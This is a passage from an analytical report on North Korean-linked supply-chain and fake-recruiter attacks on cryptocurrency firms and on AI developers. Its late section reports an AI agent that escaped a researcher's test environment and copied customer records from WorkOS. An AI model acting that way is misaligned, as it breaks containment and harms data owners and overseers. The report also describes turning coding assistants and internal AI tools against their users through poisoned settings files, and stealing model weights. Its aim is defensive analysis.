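| arrayref | 86 minutes | Anyone whose installation accepted the newest version |

The 3CX attack has features of both kinds. Its hackers infected thousands of machines and then picked out a few, much as the Mastra hackers did three years later. But they first had to spend months inside 3CX, whereas the Axios hackers needed about two weeks to deceive one volunteer. Amazon says the package attacks are far more efficient for a group seeking money than attacking organisations one at a time.

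Vanderlee and Carrera observe that people usually discover malicious packages much faster than traditional supply-chain compromises. A company that waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided the Axios and arrayref attacks. Quick discovery helps less when a company has already installed a malicious package, because removing the package from the registry doesn't remove a backdoor from the company's computers. Larsen and colleagues advised victims of the Axios attack to assume the whole machine was compromised and replace every credential on it.

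The attacks in the table are attributed to different groups, so they don't show one group changing strategy. Mandiant attributes 3CX to UNC4736 and both JumpCloud and Safe to TraderTraitor, while the firmest attributions for the package attacks are to UNC1069. If Amazon is right about debug and chalk, UNC1069 was already poisoning popular packages seven months after the Bybit theft. TraderTraitor had not given up large, targeted thefts, as Binance found in October 2026.

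The hackers can also use one method to set up the other. The attack on Bybit began with malware on one Safe developer's Mac, and a poisoned package could give them the same kind of access to another wallet supplier. They might not know what they had gained access to until they searched the machine. According to The Hacker News, Palo Alto Networks' researchers think North Korean hackers use package registries mainly to gain initial access to companies, while criminal groups use them for opportunistic theft.

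### No large theft traced so far

Google, Microsoft and Amazon have not named a large theft that began with any of these packages. On the day of the Axios attack, Larsen and colleagues warned that hundreds of thousands of stolen secrets might be circulating because of it and other recent package attacks, some of them by an unrelated criminal group. They said this could lead to cryptocurrency theft in the near term. Four months later, Vanderlee and Carrera described the Axios victims without mentioning stolen funds.

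The Axios attack became public quickly, so victims may have replaced their credentials before the hackers could use them. The hackers may also have emptied small wallets without any investigator connecting the thefts to a package. PolinRider's victims are mostly individual developers, and their losses would attract much less attention than an exchange's.

A larger theft could also have happened without its cause being public yet. Ginco's part in the DMM Bitcoin theft became public about seven months after the money disappeared. If hackers used access gained through Axios or Mastra to rob a key holder in autumn 2026, investigators might not publish the connection until well into 2027.

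## Compromised tools on engineers' own machines: Binance

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. They tricked Binance's engineers into running malware, without first breaking into a supplier. They then moved between the engineers' computers with the help of an internal AI tool and got Binance's own systems to sign the transfers.

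Almost everything known about the intrusion comes from the initial incident report Binance published on 3 November. News accounts agree mostly because they repeat that report. The table identifies the three engineers by the letters Binance gave them.

| Date in 2026 | What the hackers did | What they gained |
|---|---|---|
| June | Got Engineer A, who helped run the wallet team's systems, to install a malicious version of Homebrew | Knowledge of his job and his colleagues |
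| September | Posed as recruiters and gave Engineer B a coding test containing malware | Control of his work computer |
| 20 October | Used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of Engineer A and Engineer C, a wallet developer | A token for starting programs on Binance's servers |
| 29 October, 17:15 to 19:56 | Logged in to Engineer C's computer and used the token | Access to the wallet-signing service |
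| 29 October, 20:05 to 23:56 UTC | Had the service sign transactions | About $6.34 billion |

The login times come from Binance's report, as quoted in Muncaster's *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (2026). Onchain Diary's blog post *Binance Hack* puts the login at 20:05, the same minute the first coins left. The quoted times are more plausible, because the hackers needed time to set up their program. If those times are also in UTC, Binance had up to two hours and 50 minutes to notice the intruders before it lost anything.

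### A search result and a job interview

Homebrew is a free program that developers use to install other software on a Mac. Engineer A had searched online for a popular AI coding tool and ended up downloading a tampered-with copy of Homebrew, according to Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews*. Many coding tools can be installed through Homebrew, so a request to install it first would not have seemed odd.

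Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and changed all the related credentials. That cut off the hackers' access, but they had already learned what Engineer A did and who worked with him.

Engineer B was looking for a new job when, in September, someone posing as a project director messaged him on a genuine recruitment platform. The company did not exist, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). A supposed human resources representative interviewed him first and shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to win his trust. He then had a video call with the supposed chief executive, who asked him near the end to download a coding test onto his work computer. The malicious code ran while he was setting up the project.

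Binance called this "zero-day malware". "Zero-day" usually refers to a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, but Binance seems to have meant malware that its security tools had never seen. The malware replaced part of a legitimate development tool with a malicious version, which then connected to the hackers' server. Engineer B's security software did not detect the malware.

### Moving through the company with its own AI tool

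Binance's job titles suggest that Engineer B did not work on wallets, so the hackers needed a way to get from his computer to the wallet team's. They used the internal AI tool for this on 20 October, but Onchain Diary points out that Binance did not explain how.

The tool may have been able to run commands on employees' computers, as JumpCloud's agent could on its customers' computers. Employees may also have shared code or credentials through it, which the hackers could have read or altered. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that, whatever the method, one employee's access to the tool gave too much access to other people's systems.

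The security executive Ori Segal said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element of the attack was that the victim had an AI tool to hijack. In his view, the other steps needed no AI.

Most of the earlier attacks support him. TraderTraitor used fake recruiters against Ginco and CoinsPaid, and a stolen token to get into Safe's systems. Even the AI tool had a close precedent in the JumpCloud attack, where the hackers also spread through software that employees' computers already trusted. But IT departments have long known that device-management software like JumpCloud's is dangerous if attackers control it. They have had much less time to work out what an AI tool should be allowed to access, and more access makes the tool more useful to staff.

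Segal's argument does leave out the way the hackers took Binance's ether, which was unusual and needed no AI either.

### Withdrawals that a freeze could not stop

Engineer A's replacement computer held a token for deploying containers, which are packaged programs of the kind Docker runs. Anyone with a valid token could start a container on Binance's servers, so the hackers used this one to start their own. They then ran a malicious script against the service that signs transactions for Binance's wallets.

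An exchange handles too many withdrawals for a person to approve each one, so a service automatically signs those from its hot wallets. The service has to trust requests from certain programs inside the company. It presumably accepted requests from the hackers' program because that program was running where only authorised staff should have been able to put it. Binance said in its *Security Incident Update*, posted the day after the theft, that it had found no evidence that any private key had leaked. As at Bybit, the hackers got valid signatures without copying a key, but this time they didn't need to mislead any human signers.

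Between 20:05 and 20:09, the hackers took 233.46 million XRP from five hot wallets. They also took about 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP from other wallets, and 18,270 bitcoin in a further transfer.

To steal the ether, the hackers used EIP-7702, an Ethereum feature that lets an ordinary account authorize a smart contract to act for it. They had the signing service approve a delegation that gave their own contract partial control of a hot wallet. Onchain Diary reports that this part of the theft involved 50 signing transactions.

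Binance detected the attack that evening and tried to freeze withdrawals, but the hackers were still taking cryptocurrency nearly four hours after the first theft, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). The delegation was at least part of the reason the thefts continued. Freezing withdrawals stops transfers only from an exchange's own servers. The delegation was recorded on Ethereum's public ledger, so the hackers' contract could keep moving funds during a freeze.

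To cancel the delegation, Binance had to sign a new transaction from the same wallet. The wallet used multi-party computation, which splits a key into pieces on separate machines that must work together to sign. This makes a key much harder to steal, but it also meant nobody at Binance could quickly sign the cancellation alone. Staff had to devise a procedure during the theft. The last unauthorised transfer, of 2,961.9 ether, went through at 23:56, and Binance cancelled the delegation at 00:10.

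By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Much of this was in stablecoins, tokens worth about a dollar each that their issuers can freeze. Onchain Diary found on the public ledger that about $2 billion in two stablecoins was still at the first address that received it. Freezing the money stops the thieves from spending it but does not return it to Binance. The company said it had used its own funds to replace 98% of the missing assets by 4 November.

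### Was Homebrew compromised?

Press accounts describe the June infection slightly differently. Constantin writes of a "compromised developer tool", which could mean that hackers had tampered with Homebrew at its source. Muncaster reports more specifically that Engineer A clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a malicious version of Homebrew. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne also traces the software to an advertisement.

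The evidence therefore suggests a fake copy of Homebrew. None of these accounts mentions an intrusion at the Homebrew project or another company infected through it. Homebrew is so widely used that tampering with the real version would probably have produced many victims, and somebody would have noticed. For comparison, outsiders spotted the malicious Axios releases within about an hour.

People normally install Homebrew by pasting a line of text from the project's website into the Mac's command window. The line downloads and runs an installation script. A lookalike page can offer a different line that installs a false copy. macOS checks the signatures of apps downloaded through a web browser, but it doesn't apply the same check to a script fetched this way. If Engineer A installed his copy like this, his main protection was his own judgement that he was on the right website.

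On this evidence, the Binance theft was not a supply-chain compromise. The hackers used Homebrew's name, but they didn't tamper with its software or misuse its access to customers. Securing every Homebrew account and server would not have prevented the infection. The hackers did alter a development tool on Engineer B's computer, but only after they already had access to the machine.

Some people use the term more broadly, and Onchain Diary files its article under "supply chain". This has some basis, since poisoned packages such as easy-day-js also imitated popular software. But easy-day-js reached its victims through Mastra's genuine packages, whereas Engineer A downloaded the fake Homebrew directly. The fake Homebrew also gave the hackers only information they could use later. Binance cut off that access in June, and the hackers got back in through the fake job interview.

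### The attribution to TraderTraitor

The FBI blames TraderTraitor for the theft, and North Korea denies it. The fake job interview, the months of preparation and the interest in engineers who work on wallets all fit the group's earlier attacks. But other North Korean groups also pose as recruiters, so these details are stronger evidence that North Korea was responsible than that TraderTraitor in particular was. Michael Barnhart has observed that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese launderers, which is more specific to that group.

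Binance said it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. They included fake interviews, malicious software disguised as popular developer packages, compromised browser extensions and fake video-call apps. The company was evidently already familiar with these methods when Engineer B received his message.

### A file sent from a personal device

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes a smaller theft carried out in a similar way in 2025, in which hackers stole several million dollars from an unnamed cryptocurrency organisation. Google attributes the theft to TraderTraitor with moderate confidence.

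The hackers pretended to want help with an open-source project and persuaded a developer to download an archive file. The developer saved it on a personal device, then sent it to a work computer with AirDrop, which passes files directly between nearby Apple devices and so bypasses a company's email and web filters. The developer unknowingly carried the malware into the company, whereas at 3CX the malware stayed on an employee's personal computer, from which the hackers stole a login.

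The developer opened the archive in an AI-assisted code editor and eventually ran the archive's malicious code. Google doesn't suggest that the AI ran the code on its own. The code started a backdoor disguised as the command-line tool for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, so its name would have looked familiar to anyone checking the computer's running programs.

The hackers then worked their way from the developer's computer to customers' money.

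| Step | What the hackers used | Why the systems accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the company's cloud account | Probably the developer's active sessions and stored credentials | They were genuine |
| Reaching internal servers | A gateway server whose multi-factor login setting they had changed | The access they already had let them change it |
| Gaining wider powers | A token belonging to an automated account that builds and deploys software | The token was valid and carried high privileges |
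| Opening the customer database | A password stored in a program's settings | The password was correct |
| Withdrawing the funds | Customer accounts whose passwords and login-code secrets they had reset | The withdrawals came from accounts that had logged in correctly |

A login-code secret is the number from which a phone app calculates its six-digit codes. By replacing it, the hackers could generate valid codes. They did not need access to the signing system, because the organisation would treat a request from a logged-in customer as an ordinary withdrawal.

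Google describes most of this as "living off the cloud", meaning that the hackers relied on the victim's legitimate tools instead of bringing many of their own. The Binance hackers later did much the same when they used a deployment token to start a container. In both thefts, the hackers used a developer's computer to get a credential for the systems that run the company's software, then used those systems to reach the money.

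### Attacks that need no vendor

In both thefts, the hackers needed only something an engineer already trusted, such as a well-known program's name, a coding test or a file from the engineer's own phone or laptop. Carefully vetting every supplier would therefore not have made a key holder any safer.

Attacking a company directly also reduces the chance that someone outside it will detect the attack. Other customers' security tools helped expose the 3CX attack, but the malware on Engineer B's computer was made for a single target and apparently went unnoticed for more than a month.

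The disadvantage for the hackers is that they have to get past the key holder's own defences, which are usually stronger than a supplier's. Even strong defences may not help much. If the 57 attacks Binance stopped and the one that succeeded were the only ones that year, it stopped about 98% of them and still lost $6.34 billion.

Tyler Reguly of the security firm Fortra told Muncaster that companies should expect employees to interview for other jobs during working hours, and should limit what employees can download and run on work laptops. He acknowledged that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down without disrupting their work. Trying out unfamiliar code is a normal part of a developer's job, so the coding test would not have looked unusual on Engineer B's machine.

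Binance had more control over what a hijacked laptop could reach. It had known since June that hackers had singled out Engineer A, and had given him a new computer and new credentials. Four months later, that computer held a token with enough access for the hackers to reach the signing service.

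## How the same routes reach AI developers

On 31 March 2026, an automated job that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran the malicious Axios release. This incident is the clearest public case of a North Korean supply-chain compromise reaching a leading AI developer.

### OpenAI's signing job

macOS checks two things before it opens a downloaded app without a warning. One is the developer's signature, and the other is notarization, a record that Apple has scanned the app for malware. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the job had access to the certificate and notarization material for ChatGPT Desktop, the Atlas browser and two versions of Codex, the company's coding agent.

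Someone with both could have made a malicious program that Macs accepted as OpenAI's. They would still have had to persuade people to install it, perhaps through a fake download page. The 3CX hackers didn't have to do this, because they altered the app on the company's build servers and it went out as a normal update. The Axios hackers could have done something similar if they had stayed in OpenAI's job long enough to change an app before it was signed. OpenAI checked its published software and found no unauthorised changes.

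OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate. It cited when the malware ran, when the job received the certificate, the order of the job's steps and other factors it didn't describe. A job like this often installs packages before it receives the certificate, and the Axios malware ran during installation. If OpenAI's job followed that order, the certificate wasn't there yet when the malware started. But the backdoor then contacted the hackers' server for instructions every 60 seconds, so an attentive hacker could have waited for the certificate to arrive. OpenAI's post doesn't give the times that would rule this out, so the published evidence doesn't support a much firmer conclusion than OpenAI's.

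The company replaced the certificate anyway. Copying a certificate leaves the original in place, so the owner may learn of the theft only when malware turns up with a valid signature. Trading Technologies, by contrast, never revoked the X_TRADER certificate that hackers had used.

Replacing the old certificate meant that every user of OpenAI's Mac apps had to update by 8 May. OpenAI immediately stopped new notarizations under the certificate but waited about a month to revoke it, because revocation would have blocked new downloads and first launches of its genuine older apps. In the meantime, macOS would by default have blocked a fake app signed with the certificate because the app wouldn't have been notarized, but a user could have overridden the block.

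OpenAI traced the exposure to two mistakes in the job's setup. The job referred to a ready-made component by a floating tag, a label that can later point to different code, instead of by the fingerprint of one exact version. It also set no minimum age for new packages. The malicious Axios release was less than three hours old when the job installed it.

Nothing suggests the hackers singled out OpenAI. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* notes that UNC1069 is known mainly for stealing cryptocurrency and making money in other ways. The hackers may never have realised that one of the machines newly connected to them was used to sign ChatGPT.

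### A second package reached OpenAI's source code

Six weeks later, OpenAI disclosed another exposure, this time involving theft. The attackers had put malware in TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries, as part of a wider attack known as Mini Shai-Hulud. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware infected two employees' devices, used their access to enter some of the company's internal source code repositories, and copied a limited number of credentials.

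Those repositories held signing certificates for OpenAI's products on Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. OpenAI replaced all the certificates, and Mac users had to update for the second time in five weeks. The company said that no other information or code was affected and that it had found no misuse of the credentials.

After the Axios incident, OpenAI began setting its computers to refuse very new packages. The two infected devices had not yet received the new settings, which the company says would have prevented the download.

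OpenAI didn't name a culprit in the TanStack case, so the case is evidence of the route but doesn't implicate North Korea. It is also more worrying than the March case, in which the malware happened to land in a signing job. In May, the malware landed on two ordinary work computers and still reached repositories that held the company's signing certificates.

### Breaches at companies that serve AI developers

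In November 2025, attackers copied data from Mixpanel, which OpenAI used to analyse activity on its API website. Security Affairs' *OpenAI data may have been exposed after a cyberattack* reports that the breach followed a campaign of deceptive text messages. The data covered some API customers and a limited number of ChatGPT users. It included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account numbers, but no passwords, API keys or conversations, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). OpenAI, which did not identify the attackers, stopped using Mixpanel and warned that criminals could use the details for phishing.

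The breach at Mercor came closer to the work of building models. Mercor is a start-up that recruits experts to help produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company had confirmed the breach. The attackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets programs use many companies' AI models.

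LiteLLM was compromised through an earlier attack on Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. Hackers tampered with Trivy and stole credentials from systems that ran it. LiteLLM used Trivy in its build process, and the hackers then published malicious versions of LiteLLM. One supply-chain compromise led to another, as with X_TRADER and 3CX, but The Hacker News attributes this attack to TeamPCP, a criminal group, not North Korea.

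The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data from Mercor. The group has a reason to exaggerate, and Mercor has not given its own details. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Mercor's files may have revealed how its customers train their models, information that would be valuable to a competitor even without the models.

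Information from Mercor reportedly then helped outsiders use Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model. Fortune (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, described a small group that included a worker at an Anthropic contractor. The group used that worker's access and guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the members belonged to a private Discord channel and got in on the day Anthropic announced the programme for the model's approved users.

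Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's environment, and said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Nobody has linked the group said to have gained access to North Korea, and the group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks. Its members could send the model questions but didn't have its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, so Anthropic could cut them off by closing the route they had used. Someone who had copied the weights could have kept running the model indefinitely.

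### Where each trusted channel leads

Every trusted channel that the attackers used to reach key holders has a counterpart at an AI developer. In the table, "foothold" means only control of the channel.

| Trusted channel | Counterpart at an AI developer | What a foothold could give | What it would not give by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds | Jobs that compile, sign and publish apps and packages | Malware on customers' machines under the developer's name | Model weights stored on separate servers |
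| Identity and device management | Staff logins and management agents on work computers | Commands on chosen engineers' machines, and use of their open sessions | Systems that require a fresh login or a colleague's approval |
| Approval pages | Web pages where staff review code, approve releases or grant access | Approval of a change that the reviewers misread | An irreversible result in most cases |
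| Packages | Open-source code on laptops, in build jobs and on servers that run models | Whatever the infected machine can reach | A choice of which machine becomes infected |
| Engineers' tools and AI agents | Code editors, their extensions and coding assistants | The files, commands and credentials available to that engineer | Access that the engineer doesn't have |

*Builds.* OpenAI's Axios case belongs here as well as under packages, because the poisoned package ran inside a signing job. Microsoft had a more serious case in November 2026, when somebody published two malicious releases of its package for building AI agents, which people download about 41,000 times a week. The releases stole credentials from machines that installed them. Microsoft said only that they "were uploaded to PyPI without authorization". Novaknown's *Four Suppliers Shipped Attacks to Customers; Only Optimizely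 Says How* (2026) reports the security firm Wiz's finding that the attacker seems to have held a certificate and private key for Microsoft's internal release-signing service.

If Wiz is right, this is what OpenAI feared in March. The attacker didn't need to stay inside Microsoft's build system, because the key was enough to make a release look official. In Novaknown's account, neither company has named a suspect.

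*Identity and device management.* A hacker who controlled the service that manages an AI developer's laptops could do what the JumpCloud hackers did, and send a command to four engineers and no one else. None of the incidents above went through such a service. The nearest case is WorkOS, which sells login software that other companies build into their products. A WorkOS advertisement on Gruber's blog (2025) lists OpenAI and Anthropic as customers.

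In October 2026, an AI agent that had escaped from a security researcher's test environment copied records from a tool used by WorkOS's sales staff, according to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*. The records included customers' contact details, summaries of calls and information about product use. The researcher came forward and deleted the data.

The agent did not reach the login service, so the incident doesn't show that anyone could have signed in to an AI developer's systems. The records would still have been useful to North Korean hackers, who put a lot of work into finding out whom to deceive. The records could have shown who handles logins at each customer and what that person had recently discussed with WorkOS.

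*Approval pages.* The pages where engineers approve code changes or release new versions are an AI developer's closest equivalents, though not exact ones, to the Safe web page that Bybit used. If an intruder altered such a page, a reviewer might approve a harmful change that looked harmless. The PolinRider hackers already exploit reviewers' trust in what GitHub displays.

Websites often load scripts from outside companies, and these scripts can change what visitors see. In November 2026, attackers altered scripts supplied by Optimizely, a company that helps websites test different designs. The malicious code ran on the sites of 178 organisations, including the BBC and HSBC, and replaced cryptocurrency addresses with the attackers' own. According to Novaknown, the attackers received only about $7,100. Optimizely has not named the attackers. An AI developer would be exposed in the same way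 if an internal approval page loaded an outside company's script.

A misled engineer's mistake is easier to correct than a misled signer's at Bybit, where nobody could withdraw the transaction. Colleagues and automated tests can still find the altered code in the repository, and the company can withdraw a bad release. However, it can't undo what the release did in the meantime, such as sending credentials to an attacker.

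Packages are the route with the most evidence, and AI developers depend on some that other companies rarely use. LiteLLM is especially sensitive because it handles the keys to a company's accounts with AI services. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), in October 2026 attackers used a leaked LiteLLM master key that nobody had revoked to steal GitHub tokens and publish a malicious package on PyPI. The package stole credentials and installed a backdoor.

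The damage a malicious package can do depends on where it runs. On an engineer's laptop, it can steal any credentials kept there. On a server, if it runs inside the program that has loaded a model, it could in principle read the weights from memory without a password, but it would still have to send them to the attacker.

*Engineers' tools and AI agents.* In November 2026, Google reported that UNC1069 had used victims' own coding assistants to attack them, according to Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code*. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) describes several intrusions at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. The hackers first deceived staff with fake recruiters and meeting pages, then got into the organisations' internal code repositories.

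There they changed a settings file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, so that the assistant downloaded a backdoor when it started. Anyone who copied the project and opened it in Claude Code infected their own machine (Cornelißen, 2026, *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration*). The hackers also named their GitHub tokens after Microsoft's Copilot, presumably to make them look like part of another coding assistant.

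The file came from the company's own repository, so nothing obvious marked it as suspicious to the engineers or the assistant. The hackers didn't have to tamper with Claude Code itself. The method would work equally well at an AI developer, whose engineers use the same kind of assistant, provided the hackers could already change files in a shared project. It therefore helps them spread inside a company but doesn't get them in. The hackers used Binance's internal AI tool for the same purpose.

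Google warned in September that the rapid adoption of AI coding tools was widening supply-chain risks (Coker, 2026, *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*). A coding assistant has the same access to files and commands as the engineer using it, and may work for hours without the engineer watching each step.

### Moving money and copying weights

Hackers needed only three Ethereum signatures on one message, each 65 bytes long, to take control of Bybit's wallet. An AI developer's most valuable asset is much harder to steal because it is much larger.

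Leading developers rarely publish the size of their closed models, but the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored in two bytes each, would fill two terabytes. Sending them out over a steady one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four and a half hours. A company that monitors or limits its outgoing data might notice a transfer that large, but no network monitor would detect 65 extra bytes.

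The thief also needs nearly all of the file. Someone who loses access after copying 60% of a model's weights has little of value, while the Binance hackers profited from each transfer as it went through. To make money from a complete copy, the thief needs expensive chips to run a large model and software that fits its design, or a buyer who has both.

North Korean hackers have easier ways to get a capable model. They can download open-weight models for free. Reuters' *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools For Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the security firm Genians found signs that Kimsuky, another North Korean group, had set up tools for running AI models on its own machines. Hackers can also use someone else's account. Cornelißen notes that attackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM to take over other people's access to AI models, though he doesn't say they were North Korean.

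These differences matter less if a stolen credential gives access to the storage that holds the weights. After the attack on Trivy, intruders used a stolen AWS key to copy data from the European Commission's cloud account, including data on websites hosted for up to 71 clients. Wiz found that the attackers behind that campaign often began exploring a victim's systems within 24 hours of confirming that a stolen credential worked.

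Uber had a similar experience in 2026 through Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for its customers. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment Uber had built for Fireworks, without triggering Uber's alerts. The data David describes consisted of licences, chat transcripts and records of coding agents' work. A company that runs other firms' private models must also hold their weights, so a breach at such a supplier is probably the shortest outside route to those weights.

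Size doesn't always protect data either. If Lapsus$'s claim about Mercor is true, it took twice as much data as the hypothetical model's weights contain. Mercor was presumably not guarding those files as closely as an AI developer guards its weights, but the claim suggests that an attacker can move terabytes out of a company in this industry. WorkOS noticed the bulk copying of its records only after it ended, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system.

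A patient thief could also copy slowly. Copying two terabytes over 60 days takes about three megabits per second, roughly the rate of a single video stream. Hackers may have been inside 3CX for more than 60 days before its customers received any malware. But the thief must keep access the whole time, and the developer may replace the model before the copy is finished.

The biggest difference in the thief's favour is that copying an AI model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer might never learn of the theft. Bybit and Binance learned of their losses the same day because the money was gone, and anyone could follow it on a public ledger. The developer also could not freeze the copied weights, as Binance and others did with some of the stolen coins.

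Outsiders can therefore get into AI developers in much the same way as they get into key holders. A North Korean group already knows how to turn a stolen wallet key into money, but it would have to work out how to profit from a stolen model. The regime could also come to want a particular model for its own use, perhaps one that its developer had withheld for safety reasons, in which case the theft could succeed without making any money.

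There is little public evidence of attempts so far. Google (2026) said in February that it had not observed state-backed hackers directly attacking frontier models or AI products. It had often seen private companies try to imitate its models by collecting large numbers of the models' answers, which requires no break-in. Google's statement covers only what it could see and predates the Axios attack.

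The argument from suppliers also assumes that AI developers are hard to attack directly. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI using Claude. Breaking into a company falls far short of copying its weights, but if three people could break in, a state-backed group might be able to do so without a poisoned package.

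### AI developers as suppliers to key holders

A more obvious reason for North Korean hackers to attack an AI developer is to reach its customers. Engineers at exchanges and wallet companies use coding assistants. An altered assistant would be a better starting point than 3CX's phone app was, because it runs on the engineers' machines and they expect it to read their files and execute commands.

The hackers would need only a way to put code into a product or sign a false version of it, not the model weights. OpenAI's two exposures risked giving them such a way. In this respect, OpenAI's position in March was closer to 3CX's than to Bybit's.

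Someone has already distributed a tampered AI product this way, though without breaking into its developer. On 29 October 2026, the extension marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, served a malicious version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users installed it, according to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026). The attackers added their code in front of the genuine program, which was still in the package.

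The extension reported details of each machine, including the names, but not the values, of stored settings that probably held credentials. Like the 3CX and Mastra malware, it gave the attackers a list to choose from. It also tried to set up remote login for them. Cursor said this failed on most Macs and Windows computers because it needed administrator rights the extension didn't have.

David traces the tampering back to the Fireworks breach. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agent, and some of those records contained unredacted credentials that led to the marketplace. Fireworks had discovered the misuse of its credentials on 6 October, 23 days before the malicious extension appeared. Every company in this chain worked in AI. Nobody has publicly blamed North Korea for the attack.

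Anthropic didn't make the malicious version, and better protection of its own build system would not have stopped Cursor's marketplace from serving it. To keep malware away from its customers, an AI developer has to consider every store that distributes its software, much as Bybit had to consider Safe's web page.

UNC1069's use of Claude Code fits the same pattern. The group used it to infect more engineers at cryptocurrency companies and didn't go after the model behind it.

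## Estimating how much risk suppliers add

It is more realistic to estimate how much risk reaches a firm through its suppliers, and which suppliers contribute most of it, than to estimate its chance of being robbed by North Korean hackers in a given year. Nobody can calculate that chance, because the known cases are too few and too different. The supplier estimate requires three numbers for each supplier.

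- *a* is the chance that hackers compromise the supplier in a given year.
- *s* is the chance that they then select this firm as a victim.
- *d* is the chance that the supplier's trusted channel then leads them to the protected asset, such as a key holder's funds or an AI developer's model weights.

Multiplying the three gives the yearly chance of a loss through that supplier. The firm gets through the year safely only if it avoids a loss through every one of them, so the chance of at least one loss is

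*P* = 1 − Π(1 − *a*·*s*·*d*)

where Π means multiplying together the terms for all the suppliers.

Suppose a firm has 20 suppliers, each with *a* = 1%, *s* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2. The chance of a loss through any one supplier is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1% a year. The chance of avoiding a loss through all 20 is 0.999²⁰, or about 98%, so *P* is about 2% a year. Over ten years it would be about 18%. These estimates leave out every attack that doesn't need a supplier, including the one on Binance.

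### Where the inputs could come from

The cases give only a rough idea of *a*. Leaving aside open-source packages, North Korean hackers are publicly blamed for compromising six suppliers between 2021 and 2026: Trading Technologies, 3CX, JumpCloud, Ginco, Safe and LayerZero, whose breach led to a theft from the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO. That is about one a year, but nobody has counted how many similarly attractive suppliers the hackers could choose from. If there were about 100, *a* would be 1%; if there were 1,000, it would be 0.1%.

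We can learn more about *d*. The hackers stole money through Ginco, Safe and LayerZero, which prepared or verified cryptocurrency transactions. No theft has come to light from X_TRADER, 3CX or JumpCloud, which provided software for trading futures, making phone calls and managing devices. An intruder who got in through that software still had a lot of work to do before reaching a wallet.

A key holder should therefore give its wallet supplier a much higher *d* than its phone supplier. If one of the 20 suppliers in the example provides the firm's wallet software and has *a* = 5%, *s* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.5, it adds 2.25% a year, more than the other 19 put together, and *P* rises to about 4%. The formula is probably most useful for comparisons like this, because a firm can judge which suppliers are more dangerous even if it can't reliably estimate the risk from any of them.

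The result also depends on what counts as a supplier. A large program may use 1,000 open-source packages. If each had the values from the first example, the chance of a loss would be 63% every year, which is absurdly high. Most packages should have a far smaller *a*, and many should have a smaller *d* too.

### The average customer and the intended target

The value of *s* makes the biggest difference. JumpCloud said the hackers affected fewer than five of its more than 200,000 customer organisations, a rate below 0.0025%. Replacing 0.5 with that rate in the first example reduces *P* from 2% a year to about one in a million.

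Both results come from the same formula. The lower one is about right for a JumpCloud customer picked at random, which might be a school or a dental practice, but the hackers chose their targets deliberately. Suppose that 50 of the 200,000 customers were key holders and that the hackers selected five of them. A key holder's chance of selection would have been 10% and everyone else's zero, but the average across all customers would still have been 0.0025%. With *s* = 0.1, a key holder's *P* is about 0.4% a year, 4,000 times the figure based on the average.

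The figure of 50 key holders is invented, since JumpCloud has never said who the victims were or how many similar customers it had. The rate also depends heavily on which total is used. Dividing the five by JumpCloud's roughly 5,000 paying customers gives 0.1%, which is 40 times higher.

LayerZero's customers could have drawn the same false comfort. The company said the hackers had affected a single application, about 0.14% of those using its service, according to Blockport's *LayerZero apologizes after RPC breach led to $300M KelpDAO hack*. That implies about 700 applications. The affected one was KelpDAO's, which lost about $292 million. A supplier can truthfully quote such a percentage after an attack, but the customer with the most worth stealing learns almost nothing from it about its own risk.

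For that customer, *s* may be close to 1, because the hackers may have broken into the supplier to reach that customer, as they apparently did with Safe to reach Bybit. In such a case *a* also depends on the customer. A supplier that wins a very rich client becomes a more attractive target, which exposes its other customers to a breach that might not otherwise have happened.

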